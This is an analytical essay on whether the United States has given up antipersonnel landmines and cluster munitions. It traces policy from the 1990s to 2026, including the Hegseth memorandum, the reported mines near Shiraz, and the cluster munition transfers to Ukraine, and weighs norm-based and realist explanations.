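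An unused weapon also becomes harder to use. The batteries in American non-persistent mines wear out, and technicians cannot replace them, so the stock shrinks unless the government buys more. In 2021 Egel and Bower reported in Just Security that the United States had bought no new antipersonnel mines for more than two decades, and that bringing mines back into use would require large changes to training and operations.

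This decay continues without further decisions once buying and training have stopped. It can outlast the government that started it, because a successor has to find money, factories and instructors before it can reverse the policy. But it gives no lasting protection. In December 2025, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the services to destroy only mines that were unsafe or no longer worked, and ordered that development of new weapons for blocking ground continue.

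### Must outsiders answer to a law they rejected?

Adam Bower offers a theory of why these pressures reach states outside a treaty. He works within constructivism, a school of international relations which holds that shared ideas about proper conduct help shape a state's aims. In *Norms without the great powers*, Bower (2015) argued that a treaty belongs to a wider social system of law, principles and expectations, and that states that reject the treaty still belong to that system.

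The principle that armies should spare civilians is the most important example. The United States accepts it and has based much of its law of war on it. When most of the world says that mines violate this principle, American officials cannot easily reply that civilians do not matter, so they have to argue that American mines are different or that the need for them is exceptional. Either way, they concede that using ordinary mines in an ordinary war would be wrong.

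In 2004, the Bush administration defended non-persistent mines as "smart" weapons and agreed to phase out long-lived ones, which it could no longer defend in the same way. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* (2020) traces this process over 25 years. Successive administrations accepted more of the campaigners' description of the problem to soften criticism, but did not join the treaty. Those concessions led to a search for alternative weapons and then to changes in doctrine and purchasing, which left later governments with fewer options.

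Bower's 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, compares the Mine Ban Treaty with the International Criminal Court, which was also set up without the major powers' support. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, he found that the mine ban had a stronger effect. The court intrudes further on sovereignty, and it depends on states' resources, so powerful states can obstruct it more easily. The mine ban is much less demanding for an outsider, which can comply simply by leaving its mines in storage.

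Bower also found that states outside the ban do not always move towards it, and that some use other legal rules to argue for a narrower ban. Hegseth does this in his 2025 memorandum. He relies on Amended Protocol II, the weaker agreement that permits non-persistent mines, and promises standards that in some ways protect civilians better than the protocol requires. This fits Bower's claim that even opponents have to engage with the norm. But engaging with it may restrain them very little, since Hegseth did so while widening the permission to use mines.

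Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and the need for security, doubt that such bans change much. They argue that because no higher authority protects states from each other, a government will not give up a useful weapon to please foreign opinion. Great powers support rules that suit them, and a treaty without those powers has no one strong enough to enforce it. On this view, if a state that never joined appears to follow the treaty, that is only because the weapon no longer matters to it, and it will take the weapon up again if the need returns.

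Good evidence supports the realists' account of mines. A 1996 Red Cross study found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration approved the U.S. use of land mines*. American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War were reluctant to use them because they feared killing their own troops. Campaigners cite these findings to show that states would lose little militarily by giving up mines. But if the findings are right, the United States had reasons other than stigma to stop using them.

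Many American opponents of the treaty reject that view of mines. In *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves and Bromund (2010) argued that joining would seriously weaken the defence of the United States and its allies, especially South Korea. They also objected that the way governments had made the treaty undermined American sovereignty. They assume that the treaty would restrain the United States once it joined, which a strict realist might doubt, but they agree with realists that a state with a serious military need should not let others' disapproval decide the matter.

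### When disapproval is enough

A simple rule can express what the two sides disagree about. Let *A* be the military advantage of the banned weapon over the best substitute, *D* the direct costs of using it, and *S* the stigma cost. Direct costs include buying the weapon, training with it and clearing up afterwards. A government uses the weapon when

*A* > *D* + *S*.

A mine may be very useful, but *A* is small if drones and artillery could stop the same attack almost as well. The numbers below are invented, on an arbitrary scale, and only illustrate how the rule works.

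| Situation | *A* | *D* | *S* | *D* + *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant operation, no stigma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Uses the weapon |
| Distant operation, with stigma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Does not use it |
| Invasion of its own territory, with stigma | 12 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Uses the weapon |
| Invasion, after stocks and training have decayed | 12 | 9 | 4 | 13 | Does not use it at first |

The same stigma cost of 4 prevents use in the distant operation but not during the invasion. With direct costs of 1, stigma changes the decision only when the advantage is more than 1 and no more than 5. Below that range, the government would not use the weapon anyway, and above it, the government uses the weapon despite the criticism. A state at peace may therefore respect a ban for decades and then abandon it within months of being attacked, even if the stigma never weakened.

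Realists hold that *S* is close to zero for any serious military power and that restraint comes from a low *A*. Bower's theory implies that *S* can be large enough to matter. Either a low *A* or a high *S* could produce a long period without use, so telling which one did requires closer causal tests.

Most outside pressures raise *S*, while investors and manufacturers mainly raise *D*. Exposure is especially important because a government bears most of the stigma cost only if others find out. If exposure would cost 8 and its chance is one in two, the expected cost is 4, as in the table. If the chance drops to one in five, the expected cost falls to 1.6, and the government in the distant operation uses the weapon because 3 is more than 2.6. Poor verification can therefore weaken a ban even when disapproval remains just as strong.

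Substitutes for a weapon can restrain a government even if disapproval doesn't grow. According to Just Security, the United States has spent more than $2 billion since the late 1990s on technologies that could replace antipersonnel mines. If a substitute cut the advantage of mines in the distant operation from 3 to 1, the government would have no reason to use them even without any stigma. Stigma may still have helped by giving the government a reason to pay for the research.

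The last row of the table shows that, in an emergency, decay may keep a government that badly wants the weapon from using it until it has bought stocks and trained soldiers. This delay could matter in a short war, but in a long one factories would bring *D* down again.

*S* can also change during a war. Allies may forgive a country that is fighting for survival, so stigma may fall just as the military advantage rises. The passage of American cluster munitions through Germany to Ukraine suggests that this can happen. But a country that depends on allies for weapons and money may have more to lose from offending them during a war than in peacetime.

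Bower would probably object that the rule makes governments look too calculating. A norm can also affect which options officials consider. If officers have never trained with mines and no war plan includes them, nobody may compare mines with the alternatives. Hegseth's interim policy is meant to change that by instructing American planners to assume that non-persistent mines will be available in major contingencies and other exceptional circumstances.

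## Did the United States give up antipersonnel mines?

American forces have used almost no antipersonnel mines since 1991, but no administration has given up the right to use them. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, counted seven statements of American landmine policy between 1996 and late 2024, and Hegseth's interim policy was the eighth. The armed forces and their suppliers changed their practices much less. In the table, a persistent mine is one that cannot destroy or deactivate itself.

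| Year | Practice | Declared policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Large-scale use in Iraq and Kuwait | – |
| 1992 | Exports stop | Congress passes a moratorium on exports |
| 1996 | – | Any use needs the president's approval |
| 1997 | Production ends | Clinton declines to sign the Mine Ban Treaty |
| 2002 | A single use in Afghanistan | – |
| 2004 | – | Bush drops the goal of joining but phases out persistent mines |
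| 2014 | About 3 million mines in storage | Obama rules out production, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | No known use or purchase | Trump allows non-persistent mines anywhere |
| 2022 | – | Biden restores Obama's limits |
| 2024 | Two transfers to Ukraine | Biden makes an exception to his own ban on transfers |
| 2025 | – | Hegseth removes the limits again |
| 2026 | Anti-vehicle mines, apparently American, turn up near Shiraz in Iran | The interim policy appears to remain in force |

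### What changed before the treaty

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used more than 117,000 mines, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington. The only known American use of an antipersonnel mine since then was in 2002. Special operations troops in Afghanistan used a single mine while waiting for a helicopter to pick them up, according to Pentagon records cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces*.

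Governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. By the end of 1997, the United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines, stopped producing them and reserved decisions about their use to the president. It can't have taken these steps to comply with the treaty, which was not yet in force. The campaign for the treaty may still have influenced some of these steps. Production ended during the Ottawa Process or just after it, when American officials knew that most of their allies were about to renounce the weapon. Foreign pressure is a less likely cause of the export moratorium, because Senator Leahy got it through Congress in 1992, the year the international campaign began.

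The gap in use started even earlier, without any president having decided on it. American commanders may have met few situations after 1991 in which mines would have helped them. The treaty does more to explain why the gap lasted so long, and why the government bought no new antipersonnel mines while spending more than $2 billion on possible replacements. The United States still kept a stockpile, which FCNL puts at about three million mines.

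Campaigners cited this record as a reason for the United States to join the treaty. In Common Dreams' *Time for United States to Join the Mine Ban Treaty* (2010), they pointed out that the country had not used mines since 1991, exported them since 1992 or produced them since 1997. They suggested that it had little left to give up because it already behaved almost like a member.

### What five presidents declared

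Clinton refused to sign the treaty but set 2006 as the goal for joining it. George W. Bush abandoned that goal in 2004, according to a 2014 Just Security article. He promised instead to get rid of persistent mines, which shifted the question from whether the United States would keep antipersonnel mines to which kind it would keep.

Obama moved back towards the treaty. On 27 June 2014, the last day of a review conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique, his administration announced an immediate end to producing or acquiring antipersonnel mines. It ordered a study of alternatives and said it was "diligently" looking for solutions that would "ultimately" let the country join. The full policy ruled out using the mines anywhere except the Korean Peninsula and promised to destroy any stocks not needed to defend South Korea.

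Much of Obama's policy formalized existing practice, as Egel and Bower observed in Just Security in 2021. The United States had made no antipersonnel mines for 17 years and had barely used any for 23. But with a formal policy in place, a successor who wanted to change these practices had to cancel it and defend doing so.

American forces control no active minefields anywhere in the world, and South Korea is responsible for the mines in and near the zone that divides the two Koreas. The Stimson Center concludes that those mines do not prevent the United States from joining the treaty. This addresses only part of the military's case, because the Korean exception also covered mines that American forces might lay during a new invasion.

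Trump cancelled Obama's policy on 31 January 2020. The Department of Defense's announcement, *Landmine Policy*, called mines "a vital tool in conventional warfare". The department argued that soldiers facing a much larger enemy at the start of a war need a way to block ground and steer the enemy's movements. It said a study had found that the old restrictions left a "critical capability gap". Commanders could now use non-persistent mines anywhere in the world.

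Trump also moved landmine policy from the president to the secretary of defense, where, the Pentagon explained, policies for all other conventional weapons already belonged. This contradicted the campaign's main idea, promoted for nearly three decades, that mines were different from other conventional weapons. The stated limits on use, however, still set mines apart. Commanders could use antipersonnel mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", but the mines would "not be a default option".

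The Pentagon answered the humanitarian objection by saying that only six in a million of its mines would still be active after their set time. At that rate, the 117,634 mines used in the Gulf War would have left fewer than one live mine on average (about 0.7). Amended Protocol II allows up to one in a thousand scattered mines to still work after 120 days, a rate that would have left about 118.

The claimed rate would be a large improvement, but it leaves out the dead mines that teams still have to clear. The Stimson Center adds that the American stock dates from 1997 or earlier, so nobody can be sure how well the mechanisms still work. According to the Daily Herald, ordnance experts have long warned that non-persistent mines often fail.

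Campaign groups and several allies condemned the change. Within two weeks, officials from seven European governments, including Germany, France and Britain, and from the European Union had responded publicly, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy*. The Pentagon had anticipated some difficulty with allies. When asked about NATO countries that belonged to the treaty, it said it expected them to keep their own legal obligations.

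On 21 June 2022 Biden brought back a policy close to Obama's. The United States would not develop, produce or acquire antipersonnel mines, and would not use them outside Korea. It could transfer them only for mine detection or removal, or so that the recipient could destroy them. Outside Korea it would also not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids, a phrase that follows the treaty's own wording. On paper, the United States had accepted most of a member's duties everywhere except Korea, but a later president could cancel them without asking Congress.

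### How much did the 2020 reversal change?

Writing in Just Security about a year and a half after Trump announced his policy, Egel and Bower found that very little had changed. They reported no sign that American forces had used antipersonnel mines since the start of 2020, and the budget for fiscal year 2021 included no money for new ones. The government had still not transferred any mines to another country. It remained the largest funder of mine clearance and sent an observer to a meeting of the treaty's members in November 2020. Egel and Bower concluded that a norm can restrain a state more than its own written policy does.

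They also took the administration's secrecy as a sign that it expected criticism. The Pentagon finished its review in 2018 but did not announce the result until 2020. Their interpretation is plausible, although a new secretary of defense took over in between, which could explain some of the delay. Bower also acknowledged that he had wrongly predicted that Trump would leave Obama's policy alone because mines had become so marginal in American training and planning.

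The lack of use is weak evidence for their conclusion. Trump's policy reserved mines for major wars and other exceptional cases, and the United States entered no major war in those eighteen months, so even a military that felt no stigma would probably have left its mines in storage. The lack of funds in the budget is stronger evidence, because officials could have asked for money in peacetime. But the government prepared that budget at about the time the new policy came out, so purchasing may simply not have caught up.

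Before 2020, every system the Pentagon was developing needed a soldier to fire it, which would have made it legal under the Mine Ban Treaty. In August 2020, the department disclosed to legislators a new weapon that would not meet that requirement. Egel and Bower could not find out how far this work had gone, but they expected that a return to Obama's policy would stop it.

They correctly forecast that Biden would return to that policy. They also wrote that Trump's decision had not led other countries to relax their standards, and that Myanmar was the only state still actively using antipersonnel mines. By late 2025, however, Russia was using them on a huge scale in Ukraine, and five European members were leaving the treaty. The five cited the threat from Russia, so the American policy of 2020 was at most a small part of the cause.

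### Mines for Ukraine

The United States first clearly broke with the limits in practice under Biden, who had restored them. In November 2024 his administration agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had asked for them, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). It approved a second batch twelve days later. Landmine Monitor described the transfers as "seemingly reversing" the 1992 moratorium, the oldest formal American limit on these weapons.

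The transfers are hard to reconcile with Biden's 2022 policy, because Ukraine did not want the mines for clearance work or destruction. Ukraine was a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbade it to acquire the mines, so the United States also helped a member break the treaty by supplying them. Abramson reported that the administration called the decision a "limited exception" to its policy.

The United States argued that mines would immediately help Ukraine resist the Russian advance. The Stimson Center replied that Ukrainians would have to live with the consequences for years, and that other states would feel freer to use mines themselves. The US argument is strong in the short term, since Ukraine was losing ground to an invader that was already using antipersonnel mines extensively. But supplying the mines still contradicted US policy, which had no exception for an ally under attack.

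Mine survivors protested against the transfers at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia that November, and the Stimson Center reported widespread criticism at home and abroad. The administration approved the second batch anyway. In 2025 Landmine Monitor described member states' public reaction to several setbacks as "relatively muted", including Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty and the evidence that Ukraine had acquired American mines.

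Written policy seems to have been a poor guide to American conduct. After Trump loosened the rules in 2020, the United States made no known use of antipersonnel mines and transferred none. In 2024 Biden broke a 32-year-old limit by supplying them to Ukraine, although the rules then in force expressly forbade it. The war in Ukraine probably mattered more than either policy, because it gave the United States a reason it had not had in 2020 to supply mines.

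Egel and Bower had cited the absence of transfers as a sign that the norm held regardless of official policy, so these transfers are the most damaging evidence so far against their assessment. American troops did not lay the mines, though, so the record of their own use did not change. It is unclear whether Trump continued the transfers after he returned to office.

### The memorandum of December 2025

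Hegseth's memorandum of 2 December 2025 cancelled the Pentagon's rules for carrying out Biden's policy, which Trump had already rescinded. It orders a new policy to be written within 90 days and sets an interim policy that applies until Hegseth signs the new one. The interim policy differs greatly from Biden's 2022 policy.

| | Biden's policy, 2022 | Interim policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where forces may use antipersonnel mines | Korean Peninsula only | Anywhere |
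| Developing, producing or acquiring them | Not allowed | Allowed if non-persistent |
| Transferring them | Only for mine detection, removal or destruction | Whatever American law allows |
| Helping others do what the treaty bans | Not outside Korea | No promise |

The new policy differs much less from Trump's first policy. Its explanation of why armies need mines repeats the 2020 Department of Defense memorandum almost word for word. Both policies let combatant commanders approve non-persistent mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", without geographic limits. The new policy omits the 2020 assurance that mines would not be a default option. Commanders may approve mines when they are "necessary for mission success", which gives officers more room for judgement.

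Hegseth kept one important limit, the ban on persistent mines. Every mine American forces activate must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up feature that deactivates it. This is stricter than Amended Protocol II, which still permits some long-lived mines. So even an administration that wanted its forces to be "more lethal" did not ask to use the older kind of mine that did most to provoke the campaign of the 1990s. The administration gave up little, because the Pentagon had said in 2020 that its operational stocks contained no persistent mines.

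The interim policy also requires commanders to warn civilians before laying mines that may affect them, but makes an exception when "circumstances do not permit". Commanders must record where the minefields are and deal with the mines without delay once active fighting ends. The Department of War may keep a minimum number of persistent mines to train people to clear them, as members of the Mine Ban Treaty may.

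A further exception could matter more for future weapons. The services may buy systems that soldiers can switch on from a distance when a threat appears and switch off when it passes, "notwithstanding" the rest of the policy. The policy does not specify whether the 30-day limit would apply to them. The Mine Ban Treaty would allow such a system if a soldier had to watch the ground and fire each charge, but not if a passer-by could set off a charge once the soldier had switched the field on.

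The memorandum permits the production of new mines, but it is not evidence that anyone has made them. FCNL again counts the United States among the world's twelve producers because of the new policy. Landmine Monitor's 2025 list also has twelve countries but does not include the United States. That edition covered events up to October 2025, before Hegseth signed the memorandum.

The 90-day deadline for the review passed on 2 March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch was still asking Hegseth what the current policy was. The department does not appear to have published a final policy by early December 2026, so the interim one seems to remain in force.

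### The mines near Shiraz

On 26 March 2026, about a month into the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, photographs of small metal canisters on the ground near the southern city of Shiraz appeared on social media. Four munitions experts studied the images for the Washington Post and identified the canisters as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Three experts had told the research group Bellingcat the same, CBS News (2026) reported.

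The mines belong to the Gator system, which scatters them over a wide area. A square fitting on one of them indicates that it came from a cluster bomb dropped by an aircraft rather than a dispenser mounted on a vehicle, according to an analyst's note on the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026). The United States is the only country in the war known to have the system.

Access to the site was limited. Some of the photographs came from Iranian state media and others from Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist travelling with Iranian government representatives. CBS News could not verify the images, but Bellingcat matched some of them to a location, according to The War Zone, a military news site. The identification of the mines is therefore fairly secure, although the US government has not confirmed dropping them.

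Experts suggested a military reason for using mines there. Iran keeps ballistic missiles at sites in the nearby mountains, and mines could slow the mobile launchers that operate close to those sites. Army figures put the average Gator minefield at 650 by 200 metres, or about 13 hectares.

The BLU-91/B mine reacts to the magnetic field of a large vehicle, and the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover it. It can still harm civilians, because it sometimes explodes when people move it and its self-destruct charge may go off hours or days after it lands. Iranian media reported several deaths, some after people handled or opened the canisters. Witnesses told Lascaris that one of the dead was a 31-year-old father.

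It remains unknown whether antipersonnel mines fell there too. The Gator system can carry both kinds together, and according to an Army report, its dispensers often do. The Clinton administration tried to keep mixed systems of this sort outside the ban in 1997. The published images showed no sign of antipersonnel mines, but this is only weak evidence against a mixed load because few of the mines were photographed. Lascaris saw four, and an aircraft scatters dozens at a time. If a quarter of the load had been antipersonnel mines, four picked at random would all have been anti-tank mines about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

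Common Dreams reported that when the images appeared, Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment and the Pentagon did not respond to reporters' questions. On 3 April Human Rights Watch sent Hegseth thirteen questions in *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026) and asked for a reply by 17 April. The questions included whether the dispensers had also held antipersonnel mines and whether anyone had warned local people.

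Hegseth's rules don't require anyone to tell the public whether the mines near Shiraz were American, since a commander who approves mines has to report only to the secretary. If they were American, a commander presumably used the power to approve mines within four months of receiving it.

When the campaign published its 2026 Landmine Monitor that November, the Associated Press listed Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran for new use of antipersonnel mines, but not the United States (ABC News). On the public evidence, U.S. forces have still not used these mines in significant numbers since 1991.

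The find does weaken another part of Egel and Bower's argument, their expectation that the American ability to lay antipersonnel mines would keep decaying. If American aircraft did scatter anti-tank mines over Iran, at least one of the old systems still had working mines and crews able to deliver them, 35 years after the last known American use of such mines in war. That system can also deliver antipersonnel mines.

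## Did the United States give up cluster munitions?

The United States last used cluster munitions on a large scale in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and nobody has confirmed any American use since 2009. But the Pentagon always treated unreliable fuses as a problem to fix, not as a reason to give up the weapons. Since 2023 the United States has supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times and ordered new ones from Israel.

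### From routine use to a long gap

The Cluster Munition Coalition lists American use of cluster munitions in countries including Laos, Grenada, Lebanon and Sudan. The United States was probably also the world's largest exporter of them, sending hundreds of thousands to at least 30 countries and other areas.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American, British and French forces dropped 61,000 cluster bombs containing about 20 million submunitions on Iraq and Kuwait, according to The National (2026). NATO aircraft used cluster bombs again in the 1999 Kosovo war. One submunition from a strike on the Serbian city of Niš later blew off both arms of Slađan Vučković, a deminer, as he tried to clear it. He went on to campaign for the 2008 convention. American aircraft dropped more cluster bombs in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002. In Iraq in 2003, American and British forces used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions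 containing about 2 million submunitions.

That was a tenth of the 1991 figure. The Convention on Cluster Munitions cannot explain this part of the decline, which came five years before the convention existed. The two wars were different, and by 2003 American aircraft carried many more guided bombs.

The last known American use of cluster munitions was a cruise missile strike on al-Majala, in southern Yemen, in December 2009. The United States never admitted using them there, but Amnesty International published photographs the next year of missile parts and an unexploded submunition. The convention had opened for signature a year before the strike and took effect in August 2010.

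The United States has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since that strike, according to FCNL (2026). In the years that followed, American forces fought in Afghanistan, Libya, Iraq and Syria, mostly against small groups that moved among civilians. Cluster munitions were made to scatter explosives over columns of vehicles or massed infantry, so they have little use against such an enemy. FCNL calls them a relic of the Cold War, now that armies have more precise weapons. If that is right, American commanders had a good reason not to use them, whatever other countries thought.

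### The 1% rule

The Pentagon issued its own policy within weeks of the Dublin conference that adopted the convention in May 2008. After 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, a combatant commander had to approve any use of the older types. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) describes the policy as the US alternative to signing the convention.

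Congress used the same figure to limit exports. Since 2009, a clause in the annual spending laws has barred the transfer of cluster munitions unless they meet the 1% standard and the buyer agrees to use them only against clearly defined military targets, away from civilians. Almost nothing in the American stockpile met that standard, so the clause worked as a moratorium on exports.

A failure rate of 1% sounds very low, but cluster munitions contain so many submunitions that even a low rate leaves many duds. The American M26 rocket holds 644 submunitions, and a full launcher fires 12 rockets:

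12 rockets × 644 submunitions = 7,728 submunitions.

Multiplying that total by the failure rate gives the number of duds from one launcher's load. The rates above 1% in the table are for similar American submunitions fired from howitzers, so the results are only a rough guide to the M26.

| Failure rate | Source of the rate | Duds from 12 rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pentagon standard of 2008 | 77 |
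| 2.35% | Pentagon's upper limit for shells sent to Ukraine | 182 |
| 6% | Low end of the historical data | 464 |
| 14% | High end of the historical data | 1,082 |

Manufacturers measure failure rates on test ranges, where the ground is usually hard and the fuses are new. In war, submunitions land in mud, snow and trees, often after decades in storage. The Israeli M85 is the self-destructing submunition that did badly in the study presented at Vienna in 2007. Its maker advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1%, but researchers from Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10% had failed in southern Lebanon. A government can therefore meet a 1% standard in tests and still leave behind far more duds than the standard implies.

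The 2008 policy set a date after which the military could no longer use the old weapons, but the Pentagon made slow progress on replacements. In 2017, about a year before the deadline, it dropped the date and allowed commanders to keep using the older types until it had enough safer ones. The Pentagon cited the risk of a large ground war. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Quincy Institute, told The Intercept that officials valued cluster munitions in such a war because the weapons clear more of an area.

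The change had no visible effect on American use of cluster munitions, since the gap in use that began in 2009 continued. It did mean the old shells were still in American depots when Ukraine began to run short of ammunition, although even the original policy would not have guaranteed that they would be destroyed by then.

### Why Textron stopped

The United States last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007. After that, American production depended on foreign buyers. Textron, the last manufacturer, made the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to search for vehicles. The government accepted that the bomb met the 1% standard, so Textron could export it legally.

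Saudi Arabia bought the bomb and used it in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch documented submunitions that had failed to explode. In May 2016 the Obama administration held up further deliveries of cluster munitions to the Saudis. Textron announced at the end of August that it would stop production.

Textron told investors that orders had fallen and that the political climate made it hard to get the administration and Congress to approve foreign sales. Campaigners credited the stigma attached to the weapon, pointing to the evidence from Yemen and European funds' decisions not to hold Textron's shares. These explanations overlap, because the campaign had helped create the political climate that Textron complained about. Still, the company might have put up with the criticism if it had had plenty of Pentagon orders. It had none, so losing one foreign customer did it much more damage.

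Textron's supplier Orbital ATK made a rocket motor used only in this bomb, so anyone restarting production after Textron's exit would also have had to rebuild part of the supply chain. For almost a decade, the United States had no manufacturer of cluster munitions and placed no orders for new ones.

### Seven transfers to Ukraine

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells for 155 mm howitzers. By October 2024 it had announced six more transfers of cluster munitions. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's list, three of the seven transfers were of howitzer shells and two were of ATACMS ballistic missiles. Some ATACMS missiles carry 950 submunitions each. The administration did not specify the types in the other two transfers, and it never disclosed how many weapons it sent.

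Officials defended the first transfer by saying that Ukraine was using up ordinary shells faster than its allies could make them, and that cluster shells would fill the gap until production caught up. They also said that Russia was already firing cluster munitions with much higher failure rates than the shells being sent. Ukraine, they added, would be using the shells on its own land, had promised in writing not to use them in cities, and would record where they fell so that teams could clear them later. Biden called the decision very difficult.

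The shell shortage was a strong argument for sending the munitions, because an army without shells loses ground and the people living there come under occupation. Ukraine's consent also mattered, because Ukraine would bear most of the risk from duds. But the people who will find the duds had no say in the decision, and Russia's use of cluster munitions does not make American submunitions any safer.

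The administration's assurances about safety were weaker. The Pentagon put the failure rate below 2.35% but kept the test data classified. Historical data for the same submunitions show failure rates of 6–14%. The United States sent two kinds of shell, which hold 72 and 88 submunitions. A single shell would leave up to two duds at the Pentagon's rate and four to twelve at the historical rates.

Even 2.35% was more than twice the legal limit for exports. Biden got around the limit with a provision of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president approve such aid by declaring it vital to American security interests and notifying Congress (Human Rights Watch, *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine*, 2026). The limit had restrained exports for years partly because no president had wanted badly enough to override it.

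In February 2022 the White House press secretary was asked about reports that Russia was using cluster munitions and vacuum bombs, and said this could be a war crime. Critics quoted her remark in 2023, which embarrassed the administration but didn't change its decision, even though this looks like a case where rhetorical entrapment should work.

### How the allies reacted

Leaders of at least 22 countries expressed concern about the transfers. All but Cambodia belonged to the convention, and eleven were NATO members, among them Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Norway. Article 21 of the convention requires members to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did roughly that when he was asked about the American decision and pointed out that Britain belonged to a convention that discourages their use.

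Germany's position was harder because some of the shells were already on its territory. The United States had removed its stocks from Norway and Britain years earlier. In July 2024 the German broadcaster NDR reported that the US Army had been sending cluster shells to Ukraine through Poland from its depot at Miesau, in Rhineland-Palatinate. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention for Germany as foreign minister in 2008, said in July 2023 that Germany was still right to oppose cluster munitions but could not hold the United States back in the present situation.

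No ally is known to have reduced its cooperation with the United States over the transfers. All of them wanted Ukraine to hold out, and many were sending it weapons themselves. Their objections probably made the decision less comfortable, but after the first transfer the administration knew how mild the consequences would be, and it made six more.

In July 2025 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, proposed an amendment to forbid spending on any transfer of cluster munitions. The House Armed Services Committee rejected it 42 to 15.

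### A new shell from Israel

In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned arms company, for a new 155 mm cluster shell called the XM1208. According to The Intercept, which revealed the deal in February 2026, it is the Pentagon's largest purchase from an Israeli company in records going back 18 years. The Pentagon awarded the contract without competition, under an exception for purchases in the public interest.

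Pressure from investors made one company drop the shell but did not keep the US Army from adopting it. Another state-owned firm, IMI Systems, developed the shell as the M999, and the US military began testing it in 2017. Elbit Systems, a private company, bought IMI in 2018. Investors in countries that had joined the convention objected, and Elbit cancelled the shell and promised to make no cluster munitions. But the Israeli government had meanwhile set up Tomer, which had no such restriction and no private shareholders. Tomer replaced Elbit as the manufacturer, and the US Army then adopted the shell under its new name.

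The XM1208 should leave far fewer duds than older shells. Each shell releases nine submunitions, which burst in the air, and the Army wants fewer than 1% of them to fail. At a 1% failure rate, 100 shells would leave about nine duds. By comparison, 100 older shells that hold 72 submunitions each would leave between 432 and 1,008 at historical failure rates. Even if the new submunitions failed as often as the M85 did in Lebanon, 100 shells would leave about 90 duds. Most of the reduction comes from having fewer submunitions, which the 1% rule does not require.

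Critics of the purchase object to the shell's area effects as well as its duds. Each of its nine submunitions throws out about 1,200 pieces of tungsten, so one shell scatters nearly 11,000 over an area that may contain civilians. Alma Taslidžan of the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion told The Intercept that the weapon would be inhumane even at a failure rate of 1%. Area effects are also grounds for a ban under the convention. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions only if each one can find and attack a single target, and these appear to be made to hit whatever is below them.

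No failure rate for the M999 shell in combat is public, although The Guardian has published photographs of what appears to be a used one in Lebanon. An Army spokesman said the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's policy on cluster munitions.

Humanity & Inclusion's *HI Joins 36 Organizations to Urge the US to Stop the Purchase* describes the contract as part of a retreat that began with the transfers to Ukraine. The groups fear that the United States intends to use or export the weapons again, and the Pentagon's plans give this fear some support. The Army budgeted more than $600 million for 2022–2029 to develop replacements for its old howitzer cluster shells, a programme that began long before Trump's second term.

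In September 2026, Mines Action Canada (2026) reported that the Monitor had found evidence that the United States intends to start producing cluster munitions again. According to Handicap International, the Monitor's researchers found no sign that it had already done so. One possible route to production is a research project with plans to test rockets carrying anti-armour submunitions by 2030. These rockets might fall within the convention's exclusion for weapons that attack single targets, depending on their design.

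The United States now also opposes the convention more openly. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, after abstaining the year before. The vote has no practical effect on American forces, but abstaining had done the United States no harm, so the change looks deliberate.

### The Turkish stockpile

In August 2026 the State Department told Congress it was prepared to let Turkey send Ukraine a much larger quantity of old American-designed weapons. The notices in the Congressional Record (2026) cover 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 shells for 203 mm howitzers, and a separate certification covers 70 ATACMS missiles. Human Rights Watch calculated that the weapons together contain more than 10 million submunitions. In 1994 the US Army retired the howitzers that fired the 203 mm shells.

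If only 1% of these submunitions failed, they would leave about 101,500 duds. At 6%, the lower of the historical failure rates, they would leave about 609,000. By comparison, clearance teams in all the convention's member states destroyed 64,898 cluster munition remnants in 2025.

The State Department said that Turkey wanted to save money by reducing its older stocks and that Ukraine needed the firepower to resist the invasion. It added that Ukraine "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type". Ukraine had fired Soviet-designed cluster munitions since 2022, but it had American types largely because of Biden's transfers. The Biden administration had defended those transfers as a stopgap, and they were now part of the case for sending more.

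To block the transfer, both chambers of Congress would have had to pass a resolution within 15 days. The House was in recess until the end of August and the Senate until mid-September (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye*, 2026). The period ended without formal opposition, and Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said in late August that negotiations were continuing (Nazli, *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, 2026). It is not publicly known whether Trump has formally overridden the export moratorium, as Biden did.

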